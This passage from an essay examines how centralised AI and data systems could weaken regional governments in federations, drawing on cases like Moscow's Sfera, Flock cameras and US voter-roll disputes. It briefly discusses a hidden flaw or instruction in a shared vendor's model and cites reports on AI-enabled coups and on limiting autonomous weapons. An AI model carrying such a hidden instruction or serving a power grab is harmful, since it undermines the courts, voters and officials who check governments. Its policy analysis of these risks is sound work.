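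Driver records fall between these cases. States keep them, and police across the country look them up through a network called Nlets, which the states own. ICE uses it too, unless a state cuts off its access. New York did so with a 2019 law that requires immigration agencies to get a court order. In 2020 the federal government retaliated by barring New Yorkers from its programmes for faster border crossing, then backed down after admitting it had made inaccurate statements in court. It sued over the law in 2025, and a federal judge dismissed the case that December.

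The outcomes suggest that a state is safest when it holds the only copy of a file. One leak, or one governor who cooperates with the centre, can permanently end that protection, because even if a court orders an agency to delete the file, it's hard to prove that no copy remains.

### Centralised and fragmented surveillance

Sania and colleagues found that centralised and fragmented systems can both escape oversight, in different ways. Dividing data among many owners therefore may not protect regions.

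Their most centralised examples are the Xinjiang platform and Sfera, which recognises faces in the Moscow metro. Few institutions can veto how the people in charge use such systems, and Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts police and intelligence agencies. The city introduced Sfera as an easier way to pay fares. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. They also arrested some past protesters before major holidays, when no new protest had begun.

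Flock's network is the most fragmented of the six. Towns, businesses and homeowners' associations own the data from their cameras, and no single body is responsible for the whole network. Police must record why they search the data, but many give reasons too vague to audit. Federal agencies have also got around state restrictions by asking local officers or private owners to share data informally.

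A shared supplier can therefore let police in one state search data collected in another. In 2025 a Texas officer looking for a woman who had had an abortion searched Flock licence-plate cameras across the country, including in Illinois, which restricts the use of plate data for such purposes. A federal agency that Illinois refuses to help may need only one willing police department in another state to run the search.

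The study covers six very different systems, relies on public information, and looks for features that enable abuse rather than those that prevent it, so it can't be used to judge which design is worse. But fragmentation has the fairly clear advantage that local governments can opt out. Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, ended its Flock contract in 2025, whereas no district of Moscow could have switched off Sfera. Evanston's decision removed only its own cameras.

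### What else could protect the regions

Regions can use AI too, and Goldfarb, replying to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, suggests that small governments might gain a lot from it. But this would not by itself restore their leverage. If AI helps Saskatchewan run its hospitals better, that doesn't make Ottawa more dependent on Saskatchewan. AI would help more if provinces used it to watch the centre, for example by searching federal records for signs that an agency had broken a court order.

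States also buy their AI from the same few companies as the federal government. A hidden flaw or instruction in one company's model could affect both levels at once, and the federal government is better placed to pressure the company. According to Forethought, a recent executive order will also give parts of the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A month may not matter much now, but Forethought argues in its coup report that it could matter greatly once AI speeds up its own development.

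So far, courts have done more for the states than AI has, but the Supreme Court has twice let the administration proceed while cases over voter data continued. Public refusal may also become less effective. An agency that knew each person's address could send fewer officers for less time, giving residents less chance to film them than they had in Minneapolis. Kulveit and colleagues expect that governments with advanced AI might eventually predict and prevent unrest, and the arrests in Moscow are a crude version of that.

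Voters can still remove a government that goes too far, and in the United States state and local officials run the elections. The dispute over voter rolls therefore concerns both immigration records and one of the few regional tasks that can determine who controls the centre.

Regions have several other defences, so the claim that they have none is too strong. But most of these defences depend on judges, voters or companies, which the regions don't control.

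### Whether formal powers would survive

No federation's central government has yet been able to do all of its regions' work, so the effects are untested. China's villages had no constitutional right to the control they lost. Saskatchewan has kept its powers despite relying on federal police, but it still has its own officials and revenue.

In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the centre shares the gains only because the states could stop contributing, so a centre that could supply itself would have no reason to share. Real central governments have other reasons to keep the bargain, since regional voters choose many of their leaders and most federations can't change their constitutions without wide regional support.

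The comparison with oil states also gives only partial support. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil in 1969 and has kept them, though it still taxes its citizens heavily. Formal powers can probably last at least for a while after the dependence that supported them ends. But a central government that wanted to break the rules would have one less reason not to, because it could govern without the regions' cooperation.

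### Proposed protections and their costs

Sania and colleagues recommend strict rules on which agencies may share data and how long they may keep it. These rules would make mass searches harder, but would also let some fraud and duplicate records go unnoticed. The Medicaid dispute, in which the states could only suspect a breach, suggests that the rules need an inspector who can look inside the federal system.

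States could instead keep their records on their own systems and answer one question at a time. New York goes further with driver records by telling people when an immigration agency asks about them. An AI system could still ask enough questions to rebuild the whole file from the answers, so the state would have to limit and log the requests. This arrangement makes service slower and software incompatible, as happened in Germany when its Länder and towns put their services online separately. A state government that holds the files can also hide its friends' crimes, as West Bengal's police allegedly did.

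Another proposal is to keep people in posts where refusing orders matters. Forethought gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. In its coup report, Forethought tentatively suggests barring autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a revolt. But people are slower and more expensive than machines, and they sometimes refuse orders they ought to obey, as Southern officials did for years over school desegregation.

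A government could train its AI to follow the law rather than whoever gives it instructions. Forethought asks what such a system should do when "different authorities disagree about what's legal". This happens often in a federation. Colorado, for example, licenses cannabis shops even though selling cannabis is a federal crime. Somebody would have to decide in advance whose reading of the law the system accepts. If it always accepted the central government's, it would not give the states the protection they now get from reluctant local officers.

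The coup report also recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers, but warns that this achieves little if the suppliers all build on the same company's model. States could avoid the centre's supplier, but they would pay more and have few good alternatives. The report suggests requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. A federation could make a governor one of the approvers, much as the American constitution once left the choice of militia officers to the states. Requiring the governor's approval would have restrained Trump in Los Angeles in 2025, but would also have let Faubus block Eisenhower at Little Rock.

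Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a protection sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Some regions will get around protections themselves, as the states that handed over their voter rolls did. Governments also worry that restrictions will leave them behind foreign rivals, a concern that Forethought takes seriously. A world federation would have no foreign rivals, so it could more easily accept protections that slow its government.
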